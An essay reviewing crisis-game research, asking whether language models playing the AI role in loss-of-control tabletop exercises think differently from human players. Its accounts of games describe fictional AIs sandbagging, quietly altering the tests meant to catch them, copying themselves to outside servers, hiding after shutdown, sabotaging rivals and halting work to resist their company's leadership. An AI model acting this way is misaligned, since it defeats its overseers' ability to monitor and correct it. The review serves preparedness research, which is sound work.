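# Do language models bring non-human strategic thinking to the AI role in crisis games?

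## The AI role in crisis games and what "non-human" could mean

In a tabletop exercise, participants rehearse a crisis by talking it through. Each plays somebody with a stake in the events, such as a president, a chief executive or a newspaper editor. A facilitator describes the situation, and the participants say what they would do, under time pressure. Armies have long used such exercises as wargames, and companies and business schools use them too. *Rehearsing the Future*, an essay by a group that built one for the public, argues that their value lies in how many separate decisions combine into effects that nobody planned. In a loss-of-control exercise, an AI system has stopped doing what its developers and governments want, and the participants have to notice, agree on what is happening, and respond.

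People who prepare for advanced AI now play many of these games. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues report drawing on more than a dozen exercises with hundreds of participants for *AI 2027*, their scenario of very fast AI progress. RAND, the American policy research institute, reports hundreds of simulations in its *"Day After" AGI Games*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that matches people across most intellectual work.

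Some crisis games include an AI role, whose player decides what the fictional AI does. Each turn, the player chooses whether the AI obeys, hides what it can do, bargains or breaks away. A person who plays this role is a human role-player, and the role card is the written brief with the player's goals, abilities and limits. In its notice for the *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance lists the roles as the US government, a leading AI company, China, the press and public, and "the AIs themselves". Play starts in January 2028, when the company has just built an AI that codes as well as its best engineers. Each half-hour turn covers one to three months, and a facilitator called "Reality" plays the rest of the world and rolls dice when an outcome is uncertain.

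Other games have no player in the AI role. In Intelligence Rising, which academics have developed since 2019, players represent governments and technology companies (Axios, *Seeing the future of AI*, 2025). *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) summarises the four runs of RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers and recommended a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. It mentions no player for the agents.

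Whether the AI's attack is fixed or a person plays the AI affects what the other players learn. Advisers who face a fixed attack find out how they argue and what information they lack, but the attack cannot adapt to their answer. When a person plays the AI, the others learn from whatever that person thinks of doing, and a timid player will teach them that shutting the AI down works. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes a Washington exercise, following *AI 2027*, that taught the opposite. The AI went openly rogue and the players had every server in the world unplugged, but the lockdown took months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. The players lost because they largely agreed, at the end, that such an AI would probably outmanoeuvre everyone. They may be right, but the lesson about late shutdowns depends on how they pictured a superintelligence, and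 another group might have pictured a weaker one.

Players sometimes disagree about what the AI is. In *The Endgame*, a game for about forty people, a team of three played the AI, and some playtesters could not tell whether that team was a superintelligent system or human criminals with a jailbroken model. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, by a game designer who took part, calls modelling the AI the hardest question in the whole design. An article in the defence journal War on the Rocks notes a similar but more general problem in human wargames, where players' backgrounds produce biases that are difficult to assess or control for.

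### The claim

The argument for having a language model play the AI role goes roughly as follows. A human player brings human fears, ambitions and habits to the role. A language model is a different sort of thing, so its moves should be less human, and the other players will face something closer to the system they are preparing for.

Nobody seems to have made this full argument in print. The related remarks that exist are nearly all about military strategy or foreign adversaries. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) says models can "generate ideas without human bias or emotion" and treats this as a point in favour of using them in strategic work, though it also lists empathy and creativity among the things that strategy needs from people. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of models in simulated nuclear crises, goes further. It cites earlier tournaments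 of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or betray, as evidence that language models are "a new form of strategic intelligence".

Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs wargames at the Hoover Institution, comes closest to claiming that language models bring non-human strategic thinking to the role of a player. In Tech Brew's *ChatGPT likes to fight. For military AI researchers, that’s a problem*, she says that her outlier players interest her most, "because Putin is not like the majority of my players", and the article adds that a chatbot's unpredictability may be an asset when it plays a foreign power. She also says that models are "at best mimicking the way humans make choices". The two remarks are more compatible than they seem, since an outlier among human players is still human. A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred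 AI (HAI), by contrast, warns that models may decide with less emotion than people do, and that the result may be less predictable and more escalatory.

Several of the reasons people give for using a model in a crisis game, such as cost and scale, would hold even if models played exactly like people. George Mason University's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) argues that human experts are costly and hard to scale in the enemy's role, and that their availability and biases limit the exercise. *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, from the AI Futures Project, suggests an online version of the group's game in which models play the other characters, so that it can run without a facilitator.

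Ability is also separate from non-human thinking. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler worries that his plans in the AI role were probably worse than a real superintelligence's. His concern is that he was too slow or not smart enough, and a reader of the megagame essay suggested addressing that problem without a model, by having an online crowd play the AI together.

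### How a language model arrives at a move

A language model is a very large set of numbers that turns a stretch of text into a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer runs an enormous body of text, most of it by human writers, through the model and adjusts the numbers at each step so that the word that actually came next becomes more probable. The model can then continue a treaty, a staff memo or a story about a rogue computer much as the writers of such things would. The piece in War on the Rocks suggests that nuclear strategists may now have a responsibility to consider, when they write, how AI systems will understand nuclear war. Writers on rogue AI are in the same position. *AI 2027* and many players' accounts of the games are on the open web, so a model in the AI role may already have been trained on the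 plot of the game it is playing.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, usually comes next. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second model to predict which answer they would prefer. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. Much of a chatbot's courtesy, caution and tendency to refuse some requests comes from this stage, which may also narrow its range of answers.

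Recent models then go through reinforcement learning on tasks. The model attempts a programming or mathematics problem many times, a program checks each result, and training strengthens the steps that led to success. Nobody needs to have written those steps beforehand or to like them.

When a model plays a crisis game, the prompt gives it its role and situation. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) describes Snow Globe, an open-source system that automates wargames in which players answer in free text instead of choosing from a menu. For each move, Snow Globe sends the model the history of the game so far, a written persona that serves as the role card, and the question "What action or actions do you take in response?" The model chooses each piece of its answer with some randomness, so two runs (complete plays with the same model and prompt) come out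 differently. In a separate call, a model acts as umpire and combines the players' plans into a story of what happened, with an instruction to include unexpected consequences.

The role card can matter a great deal. Hogan and Brennen staged a crisis between two invented countries that both want the same province. They gave each leader either a "dove" card, which prioritizes avoiding war, or a "hawk" card, which accepts war if the national aim requires it, and ran each pairing 20 times. Two doves ended up in armed conflict once, a dove and a hawk four times, and two hawks 14 times. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso, Ganz and colleagues instead found that changing the descriptions of the human players a model was simulating made no significant difference, even when the descriptions were "pacifist" and "aggressive sociopath". The studies differ in too many ways for a clean comparison,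 but one obvious difference is that the hawk card states an objective and gives permission to start a war, while "pacifist" describes a temperament and leaves the model to work out how to act on it.

Both sides can build an opening argument from this sequence. Skeptics can point out that people wrote the text, rated the answers and wrote the role card, so it would be odd if the result were very foreign. Supporters can answer that no single person has absorbed so much text, that a model has no body or career to lose, and that training on tasks rewards what works whether or not a human would have thought of it. Zhao, an analyst whom TechSpot quotes on simulated nuclear crises, suspects that models "may not understand 'stakes' as humans perceive them". Settling the dispute requires examining a model's moves, because a description of the training doesn't show how far the later stages have shifted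 that model away from its human sources.

### Four things "non-human" could mean

People use "non-human" to describe at least four different findings. The invented examples below show how each might appear in a rogue-AI game.

- A difference in frequency: the model makes the same moves as people but in other proportions. For example, human role-players have the AI copy itself to outside servers in the first turn of three games in ten, and the model does so in nine.
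- A difference in repertoire: the model makes moves that people in the same seat do not make. For example, it offers to hand back one data centre a month in return for a legal right to keep running, and none of several hundred human role-players has ever tried anything like it.
- A difference in goals: the model pursues ends that people do not hold. For example, with the goal left blank on the role card, it gives up one advantage after another to keep a conversation with the safety team going.
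- Likeness to real AI: the model's play matches what real AI systems do better than a human role-player's does. For example, it quietly alters the test that was supposed to catch it, as real systems in that position have done, while the human role-players plan a coup.

Evidence for a difference in frequency is probably the easiest to collect and to read too much into. *Not Yet* (2026) reports a tournament of Colonel Blotto, a game in which each side divides a fixed stock of resources among several contests and tries to commit more than its opponent in enough of them to win. The language models' allocations were systematically different from people's, but they were also more stereotyped. People's allocations beat them because people better anticipated what their opponents would do. An organiser who seats a model because its play is "systematically different", hoping to be surprised, might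 get a more predictable player than the person it replaced.

A new move can serve an ordinary goal, such as winning, and a strange goal can come from the role card. *The Treacherous Turn is finished* announces a tabletop game whose players together play an AGI that must maximise expressions of human happiness. People play it even though hardly anyone wants that above all else. So if a model given the same card pursues the same goal, the card explains the behaviour and the model's own goals remain unknown.

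Likeness to real AI matters most for a loss-of-control exercise, and the other three senses do not establish it. A model could play in ways that no person would and still not resemble any AI system that people will have to contain. Real systems, which are trained on the same human text, could also turn out to misbehave in rather human ways. In that case, a model that played unlike a person would mislead participants, and a person might play the role better. Testing the first three senses requires records of people in the same role, while testing the fourth requires records of what real AI systems have done.

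The argument has one advantage for the AI role that it lacks for a foreign power. A model playing an AI at least belongs to the broad category it portrays, whereas a model playing Russia is imitating people, and Russians can check the result. But a chatbot with a role card may be a poor guide to a later, more capable system with aims of its own.

### What people have tried

Language models already play several roles close to the AI role. The first case study for Snow Globe was HAIWIRE, an exercise about incidents with AI, in which Hogan and Brennen had one model stand in for the whole group of human responders. In their sample game, a company's chess robot has broken the finger of its seven-year-old opponent. The model, playing the company's management, apologises to the family, orders an investigation, considers a recall and promises more safety training. When an inject (a scripted new development)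 reveals that the staff are furious about the secrecy, it promises open forums and regular press releases. These are conventional responses to a crisis, which fits the purpose of the exercise. Hogan and Brennen wanted a substitute for the "collective wisdom" of human participants, which is nearly the opposite of non-human strategic thinking. The simulation took less than a minute, compared with twenty minutes or more for a small human group.

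A proof of concept from 2026 had models play the AI companies in a race for computing power, capital and influence. Claude played Anthropic, GPT played OpenAI, Gemini played Google DeepMind and DeepSeek's chat model played DeepSeek. Each turn covered a year, and each company took up to two actions from a list of seven, such as buying chips or lobbying its government. Panels of models vetted the moves and scored the outcomes. Over dozens of three-year games, the players' goals followed the scoring. They gathered resources when the score put more weight on resources, and became more honest and restrained when it put more weight on the panels' judgement of their conduct. The DeepSeek player did keep drifting towards more openness than its starting values implied, which could look like a goal of its own, but the builders did not know the cause and suspected their own design. The game also rules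 out any difference in repertoire, because players could choose only from the seven listed actions.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), a study of how weaker systems might supervise stronger ones, includes a fully automated wargame in which models played both a fictional company's AI and its monitor. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to play, and the models that took part had roughly similar strategy profiles. Because no humans played either role, the game cannot show whether the models played differently from people. Its designers also caution that role-playing an escape is significantly different from carrying one out. No published loss-of-control exercise seems to have put a language model in the AI role alongside human players, so most of the evidence on the claim comes from related settings.

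## How people play the AI

Calling a language model's play "less human" compares it with how people play the AI role, and there is little evidence about that. Most of the evidence comes from accounts that players wrote afterwards, often about one memorable decision. These accounts probably favour surprising games over dull ones. When a reader of an online discussion asked whether anyone had collected stories from the AI Futures Project's exercises, none of the replies pointed to a collection.

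### Goals from a dice roll

When Adler played the AI, about a dozen people sat around a conference table. The US president and the chief of staff were opposite him, and to his left one man represented the entire AI safety community. Adler first rolled dice to determine his character's values. He got an AI that was not evil but would choose its own preservation over doing right by humanity if it could not have both. The dice reflect a view Adler shares with the organisers, that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as people want, so the first powerful ones might share human values or might be misaligned, meaning they pursue something else.

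The rules also set the AI's abilities, which grow each round at the pace *AI 2027* forecasts and include skill at training still stronger systems. The player doesn't get any cleverer. A facilitator can rule that a hack succeeds, but somebody still has to think of it, so Adler's doubts about his own plans presumably apply more to the last rounds than to the first.

Dice rolls can greatly affect how the game ends. At a conference in November 2024, two groups played the exercise with a scenario set in 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, played OpenAI in one of them. In *AI 92: Behind the Curve*, he reports that his group reached a good ending only because the dice roll made the AIs' goals close to "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposed goal of doing what humanity would want if it knew more and reasoned better. He thinks misaligned AIs are far more likely in such a scenario,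 and he expects the game would have ended badly with them because the players' pause on AI development was too loose to work.

Jan Kulveit, who played the AIs in that game, may not have needed much cunning. Mowshowitz concluded that everyone will delegate to AIs that merely seem helpful and aligned, since each side expects its rivals to do so. If he is right, a cleverer or stranger player in the AI role would have made little difference to that part of the game. Mowshowitz still calls the role the most challenging one, and a commenter on his post said, without giving a reason, that not having AIs play the AIs was a missed opportunity.

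Another participant has written about two AI Futures exercises with opposite outcomes. In one, the US government was competent and very worried about AI, and the humans won easily after it led an international agreement to pause development. In the other, China had the competent and worried government, the American labs and the other players behaved roughly as the participants expect them to in reality, and the AIs won easily. The participant attributes the difference to bargaining power. A United States that offers a pause is giving up a race it would probably win, so China will accept almost any share of the benefits, but a worried China has nothing to offer a United States that is ahead and does not care about the risk. One of the organisers thought China could have played more boldly. On either view, the human governments decided the outcome, so it is weak evidence of how well anyone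 played the AI.

In the China game, the AI player drew goals from a distribution that included aligned, misaligned and mixed goals, and ended up with an AI that sought power within some ethical limits. The American labs' safety tests did not catch this, because they mostly checked for flagrant misbehaviour that this AI would have avoided. One of its goals was to follow its spec, the document in which a developer sets out how its model should behave, and the group used OpenAI's real spec as a reference. The AI therefore put principles such as human rights first and obedience to its system prompt (the standing instructions that an operator gives a model) second. When a power struggle broke out inside an American lab, it became important who physically controlled the computers and could write the prompt. Hardly any human's loyalty passes to whoever controls a computer, although people do serve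 offices whose holders they dislike. A human role-player nonetheless seems to have worked out what such a loyalty implies.

So the dice already give a human player unusual goals without any language model, which is the difference in goals described in the previous section. A model that received the same result would start with the same goal. It could add something only in how it pursued that goal or in how it acted in situations the role card didn't cover. Those situations raise the separate matter of goals that training has put into the model. The dice, though, can only select from a list that people wrote.

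Players have also surprised one another with how they pursued their goals. In one exercise, the AIs were all misaligned, and they refused to build more powerful successors because they did not think they could control them. In another, the Western AI was aligned, but the other players did not know this. Whenever they tried to draw out its full abilities, it announced that it was sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, and they took this as proof that it was dangerous. Its player said afterwards that they had wanted a smooth transition to a world with AGI. In a third game, the American AI wanted human flourishing but distrusted the administration that had taken over its company. It stopped all work on new capabilities until people it trusted were in charge, though it was willing to sabotage China's progress in the meantime. The participant who described this game did not find it realistic,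 because the AI had started with an optimistic mix of values.

People playing the AI have gone on strike and openly admitted to sandbagging, so a language model doing either doesn't show that it uses strategies people don't.

### A whole table for the AI, or nobody

Kokotajlo (2023), in *The Treacherous Turn is finished! (AI-takeover-themed tabletop RPG)*, describes a game in which the players jointly play the AI and a game master controls the humans who try to stop it, reversing the usual arrangement. The AI in the starter scenario was built to play games and treats the real world as a new game, scored by expressions of happiness. The players choose upgrades for the AI and keep notes on their schemes, while a web tool tracks the time and the AI's long computations.

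Kokotajlo recommends the game as a way to look at safety measures from the attacker's side. When that pitch put off a reader, he replied that the team had optimised the game almost entirely for fun, and that the realism added to the fun. The game is limited as evidence about human play because the rules require everyone to scheme, so plotting shows only that the players understood the game. But every group that plays the starter scenario has the same goal, to take over the world for the sake of smiles, so differences between groups must come from their methods. Records from many groups would make a decent catalogue of the methods people think of.

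No one plays the AI in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises. According to Smith and colleagues, all fifty participants across the four runs played the government side, and the facilitator played the national security adviser. In the first turn, participants learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, but not who was behind it. In the second turn, set a week later, a briefing attributed the attack to AI agents "without known motives", which were spreading through the world's digital systems and taking control of factories. The agents did not communicate with anyone.

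To recommend a response, the participants had to guess at the agents' goals and psychology, and they said they needed to understand both better. In all four runs they wanted to attack the agents, with options ranging from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. The game ends after the second turn, so the participants had to imagine any reply from the agents, such as an offer of a truce.

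This was a reasonable trade for RAND's purposes. An exercise took two hours, participants didn't need to prepare, and different groups faced nearly the same crisis, so analysts could look for issues that kept coming up. One was that participants' preferred response depended heavily on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. If a live player had made decisions for the agents, each group would soon have faced a different crisis. Putting a language model in the AI role would create the same problem.

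### Habits that might limit a human player

The argument for giving the AI role to a language model assumes that people bring habits to it that narrow their play. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) offers some indirect support. It reports the impressions of the three lead facilitators of Intelligence Rising, the game of governments and companies, from 43 games. They found that even US citizens were not good at switching quickly from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. If that is hard, playing an AI should be harder, but this is an inference, since the game has no AI role and the facilitators did not measure anything. They could notice a weak portrayal of a president because everyone at the table roughly knows how Democrats and Republicans behave, whereas an unconvincing AI is much harder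 to spot.

Players may tend to assume that the AI wants above all to survive. Adler's account isn't evidence of this, because he got that priority from a dice roll. Survival also helps with almost any goal, since a system can't pursue one after being switched off, so a player who protects the AI may be reasoning well. If players have a human bias here, it may be in what they count as survival. They may picture the AI as having one body, as a person does, when losing a few hundred copies might not matter to an AI that runs as thousands.

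The AIs that refused to build successors are a harder case. Their refusal looks like the caution of a ruler who fears an heir, and players who discussed it online disagreed about whether a real AI would act that way. One argued that AIs would be under the same pressure as people, because if one refuses, another company's AI will go ahead, and developers will favour AIs that believe their safety techniques work. Another replied that people race ahead largely because they are unsure how real the danger is, and that more capable AIs would be less unsure. A third pointed out that a machine slightly smarter than people might solve the control problem and go on to build a successor. The refusal could be a human fear that the players projected onto the machine or a sound strategic judgement, and the game doesn't provide a way to tell which.

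The limit on the player's attention is easier to establish. If a half-hour round covers one to three months, each minute of the player's time has to cover one to three days of activity by every copy of the AI, and the player also spends some of those minutes negotiating. A commenter on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* who had also played the AI Futures exercise was frustrated by the limits of the medium, including the gap in bandwidth between an AI and a human player. The commenter also wanted accurate responses to players' creative strategies, but in both games the game master had to improvise rulings quickly. A faster AI player would not fix that and would probably make it worse, because the overworked game master would have more moves to judge.

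People have found partial ways around the attention limit. The AI player in the China game had AIs with different system prompts come into conflict with each other. A reader objected that this was still far too few AIs, since he expects thousands or millions with separate goals. One of the people involved in the game answered that the five largest factions held about 90% of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people, so a handful of factions was a fair approximation. That seems right about which factions matter, but it doesn't help the player keep up with everything each faction could be doing at once. The Treacherous Turn has several players control a single AI together, but this makes the AI act by committee.

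The evidence that players borrow their plots from fiction is the weakest. The AI Futures exercise takes its pace from a published scenario, and The Treacherous Turn is built around a takeover, so both designs give the player part of a story. Otherwise, the accounts contain little sign of borrowing. The AI that won the China game relied on persuasion. Once everyone important had an AI adviser, it could exploit their quarrels, and the people it influenced could rewrite its spec to suit its values. The participant who reported this was not sure that real AIs will be as persuasive as the ones in the games. Players may well borrow from fiction without noticing, but language models may borrow from it too.

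## National security experts and language models in the same crisis game

No model took part in the games those human role-players described, so we can't tell from their accounts whether a model would have played the AI differently. In the closest direct comparison, researchers at Stanford had national security experts and language models separately play the same wargame, a naval crisis with no AI role, and compared their choices.

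*Human vs. Machine* exists in two versions. The one in the October 2024 conference proceedings has 107 experts in 21 teams and two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A longer version has 214 experts in 48 teams and adds GPT-4o. The longer version is the better record of how experts play because it has twice as many of them, and the proceedings version is useful mainly for seeing which results changed. All three models are several generations old, so the results are weak evidence of how a current model would play.

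### The game

The game takes place in 2026. The United States has promised Taiwan new weapons, China has answered with exercises that look like a rehearsal for an invasion, and an American carrier group is near the Taiwan Strait. Chinese maritime militia boats crowd the American ships and fire light weapons at a helicopter. Each team plays the deputy cabinet officials who advise the president. The president has given them three priorities, in order: protect American service members, limit damage to the carrier group, and avoid escalating the crisis.

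In the first move, the team recommends rules for opening fire and decides how far to trust a new AI system that can aim and fire the ships' defences. It can choose any of seven options, ranging from holding fire at all costs to letting the AI fire on its own. Before the second move, the president sets the system to fire automatically, whatever the team advised, and it kills Chinese fishermen. The team then chooses any of 14 responses, including diplomacy, economic punishment, cyber operations, a military draft and an invasion.

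The researchers varied three facts at random between games. The AI system was either 70–85% or 95–99% accurate, its crew had either basic or thorough training, and after the shooting China either tried to take control of the air and sea around Taiwan or pulled its boats back. Each model ran ten simulated teams through all eight combinations, for a total of 80 games per simulation setup.

A single model wrote the whole conversation between the six officials, about 1,050 words per move, and then selected the team's choices. It was told to "be as accurate to how humans would behave as possible". This limits what the study can show about the AI role, because any departure from the experts was a failure to imitate them, and the study didn't test how the models would play without that instruction. The models and the experts also chose from the same fixed menu, so neither could take an action unavailable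 to the other.

### Agreement on about half the actions

The researchers compared how often the experts' teams and the simulated teams chose each action. GPT-3.5, the oldest and weakest model, was closest to the experts, with no significant difference on 16 of the 21 actions, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

A lack of significant difference is only weak evidence of agreement, because a small sample can hide real differences. In the proceedings version, *Human vs. Machine* found no significant difference between the experts and GPT-3.5 on 13 actions, and between the experts and GPT-4 on 8. The number of matches rose when the number of experts doubled, even though a larger sample should have exposed more differences. The model runs appear to be the same in both versions, so some of the original gaps probably came from the quirks of a small group of experts.

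All three models chose "hold fire unless fired upon" more often than the experts did. GPT-4 and GPT-4o also more often let the AI pick targets while a human decided whether to fire. In the second move, all three were more likely than the experts to increase defence production. Their other choices differed, with GPT-3.5 favouring a draft, GPT-4 domestic intelligence work, and GPT-4o special operations.

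The models were more willing than people to use the new weapon but less willing to shoot first, so they were not simply more aggressive. The clearest case of aggression was GPT-3.5, which chose to fire at Chinese vessels in about 23 more games per hundred than GPT-4 did, and chose a military draft in about 52 more. It also fired on the vessels in about 17 more games per hundred when the briefing included the president's priorities than when the researchers left them out, even though one priority was to avoid escalation. Perhaps the order to protect American lives, which came first on the list, outweighed it. In another Taiwan wargame, at George Mason University, people were consistently more aggressive than the models, according to the National Security Institute's *NSI Cyber and Tech Center Publishes New Report* (2024).

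China's behaviour after the shooting changed the choices of both the experts and the models. The weapon's accuracy and the crew's training made no significant difference to the experts' choices. Among the models, only GPT-3.5 responded to training. But in the proceedings version, both models responded to accuracy and neither responded to training, which suggests that these results depend on details of the analysis.

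The researchers also checked whether a team's first move predicted its second. They counted a move as aggressive or de-escalatory by setting the number of aggressive actions in it against the number of de-escalatory ones. The longer version gives these probabilities:

| Teams | Aggressive second move after an aggressive first | Aggressive second move after a de-escalatory first |
| --- | --- | --- |
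| Experts | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4 | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.86 |

Every group was somewhat consistent between its first and second moves, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were less so. A cautious first move lowered the probability of an aggressive second move by 0.29 among the experts and 0.26 with GPT-4, but only about half as much with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

I would not rely on the absolute numbers, since 12 of the 14 responses in the second move count as aggressive, including gathering foreign intelligence and preserving the status quo. A team that chose those two along with diplomacy would be classified as aggressive. The researchers call their classification subjective and use it only to compare players.

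### "Farcical harmony"

The simulated officials hardly argued. Each spoke about once, named a preferred option and agreed with whoever had spoken before. The researchers call this a "farcical harmony", and it persisted even when the instructions required the players to reach agreement through discussion. In one conversation written by GPT-4, the Deputy Secretary of State says she would rather hold fire at all costs, concedes in the same sentence that this may not be practical, and then supports the option everyone else wants. All six sample conversations in the longer version end with "hold fire unless fired upon", and five also put the AI in charge of aiming and a human in charge of firing. GPT-4's discussions were better than GPT-3.5's, and the researchers expected more capable models to improve further.

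The dialogue still affected the models' choices, which were less aggressive when the researchers had the models state a team's choices directly. Longer dialogue brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts' level of aggression and pushed GPT-4o past it. It also led all three models to select more actions, which took them further from the experts. A model's apparent strategy in this game therefore depended partly on how much it wrote before choosing.

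Descriptions of the players had much less effect. Changing the mix of ages, genders, professional backgrounds and experience made no significant difference to any action. Describing every member of a team as a pacifist or a sociopath also made no significant difference, for any of the three models. Human teams of pacifists and sociopaths would presumably have acted differently from each other, at least in how they treated the fishermen's deaths.

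### Average, typical and mixed strategies

These results fit two explanations. The models may make strategic choices that people don't, as the argument for giving them the AI role requires. Or they may blend the people in their training data into one average person and lose the extremes, in which case a model in the AI role would play like a typical human player.

"Average" can mean several things here, and each would look different in a game. Suppose that of ten people who play a rogue AI, six cooperate and wait, three immediately copy the AI to outside servers, and one goes to a newspaper to ask for legal protection.

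- The average strategy blends all three. The AI mostly cooperates, copies a little of itself and drops a hint to a journalist. Nobody played this, and it is probably worse than any of the originals, because the AI gets caught for very little gain.
- The typical strategy is the most common one, so the AI waits in every run.
- A mixture keeps the strategies separate and plays each as often as people do. Over a hundred runs the AI waits about 60 times, copies itself about 30 times and calls the newspaper about 10 times.

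Only the mixture preserves the player who calls the newspaper. A halfway case may be the most realistic. If people play strategy *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, a narrowed model might play it with probability proportional to *p*ᵢ raised to a power β greater than 1. With β = 2, shares of 60%, 30% and 10% become about 78%, 20% and 2%. Every strategy is still possible, but an organiser who runs the game five times has about a 90% chance of never seeing a player call the newspaper.

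A number-guessing example in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) looks like this halfway case. People's guesses cluster at 33, 50 and 66. The model reproduced all three peaks but gave the numbers in between much less often than people did. A model that averaged people's guesses would have kept naming one number in the middle.

*Human vs. Machine* has some evidence of averaging in the stricter sense. GPT-4 and GPT-4o overused the option in which the AI aims and a human fires. That option is the midpoint between full automation and full human control, and the sample conversations usually end with it as a compromise. The sociopaths who played like pacifists are also consistent with averaging. But averaging can't be the whole explanation, because the three models differed too much to have all averaged the same kind of people. For example, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by about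 52 games per hundred in how often they called up a draft.

Human and simulated teams can choose each action equally often and still play differently. Suppose half of the human teams choose both sanctions and cyber operations and the other half choose neither, while half of the simulated teams choose only sanctions and the other half choose only cyber operations. Each action then appears in 50% of games for both groups, but no simulated team has played like any human team. To detect whether simulated teams lack the extremes found among human teams, researchers need to compare whole strategies and how widely they vary.

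This matters to Jacquelyn Schneider, one of the study's researchers, because she is interested in outliers such as Putin. According to Tech Brew, she was building a wargame in which an AI plays the enemy side and mimics the Chinese or Russian government, because people with enough cultural knowledge for those roles are hard to find. A model that makes everyone act like a reasonable deputy secretary would be least useful there. The objection applies less to her second intended use, which is having the model point out something important that the humans have missed. A model that blends the views of many experts could do that for any single team, since each team lacks some of what the others know.

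### Newer models in crisis simulations

Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, with students instead of experts. Groups at American universities had played four crisis simulations about the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire in the United States. In each round a group chose one economic, one security and one political action from menus of three to six options. The researchers gave the same briefings and menus to Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3, Grok 4.1, Mistral 3 and Qwen 3.5-Plus.

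In the first round, the models picked the same action as the students 25% (Grok) to 54% (Gemini) of the time. In the second round, they did so 16–33% of the time. Random picks from menus of that size would match 17–33% of the time, so by then the models agreed with the students little more often than chance.

I doubt this is much evidence that models play differently from people, or that the difference grows as a game goes on. The students heard and discussed the results of the first round before they chose again, but the prompt published with the study has the model decide both rounds for all the countries in a single answer. If the researchers used the prompt that way, the models lacked information that the students had. The study also doesn't show how often two groups of students would have agreed with each other, so we can't tell whether 54% is low.

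The models agreed with one another only slightly more than with people. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.41 among the models and 0.39 with the students included. The models' explanations were more alike than their actions. For every model, the most common main argument was stability and de-escalation, at 34–38% of explanations, and openly adversarial reasoning was rare. Yet all six chose significantly more severe actions in the second round than in the first. Solopova and colleagues warn that this shared outlook may keep models from representing leaders who think in terms of power, a concern similar to Schneider's about Putin.

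### Do newer models still flatten people?

The best measurements of lost variety come from outside wargaming, in research that uses models in place of survey respondents. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested "digital twins", models that each answer as one real person after receiving that person's answers to more than 500 questions. The team then ran 19 new studies, measuring 164 outcomes, on both the people and their twins.

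The twins varied less than the people on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The correlation between a person's answers and the twin's averaged about 0.20, so a twin's answer is a poor guide to how that person differs from others. The 500 answers moved the model some way towards the individual, but the twins stayed closer to the model's default. On a scale from 0 to 1, their answers were on average 0.252 away from the real person's and 0.175 away from those the same model gave with no personal information.

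The twins also differed from people in a way that averaging doesn't explain. They tended to answer correctly when a question had a correct answer, and they made the textbook choice more often than people did. In one case they showed a well-known human bias strongly in the classic experiment, which was probably in the model's training data, but not in a new experiment. A model in a crisis game could likewise play convincingly like a human in familiar scenarios but not in new ones.

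Defenders of the method reply, among other things, that other tests went better. Peng and colleagues themselves report an earlier study in which twins built from two-hour interviews were 85% as accurate as people reproducing their own answers, and another that reached 88%. They object that those tests relied on well-known surveys and experiments that may be in the training data, and that accuracy looks impressive without a baseline. In their own study the twins' accuracy was 0.748, compared with 0.734 for the model with no personal information and 0.629 for random answers.

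There is some evidence that better models won't quickly fix the problem. Peng and colleagues used GPT-4.1 for their main results and then tried others, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. None did better than GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned down, which reached a correlation of 0.232. However, they tested only a few models, and newer ones have come out since.

The most promising reply is that the descriptions lack detail. *Using Large Language Models to Construct Virtual Top Managers* (2026) reviews work in which life stories, values and psychological profiles made simulated people differ more from one another and decide more like real people. In the digital-twin results, richer information also raised the correlation above the 0.145 found with demographics alone, but the twins still varied less than people did. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion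 from a wider set of studies.

The gain is even smaller in strategic games. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gave models the profiles of 50 human participants in a game where players try to match or avoid each other's answers. The profiles made the models play more like people, but the models still did significantly worse than people when the aim was to differ, which is a skill an AI player needs to surprise its opponents.

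How an organiser prompts the model may matter as much as the description. In *What Would GPT Click* (2026), models predicted where people would first click in usability tests. When the researchers simulated participants one at a time, they picked on average only 1.16 different options per task between them. Simulating the population in a single prompt gave a better match in 96% of tasks, but mostly because the one-at-a-time simulations were so poor. An organiser could copy this for the AI role by asking the model for a list of strategies with rough odds and then rolling dice, as the AI Futures exercise already does for goals. This would bring back rare strategies only if the model lists them.

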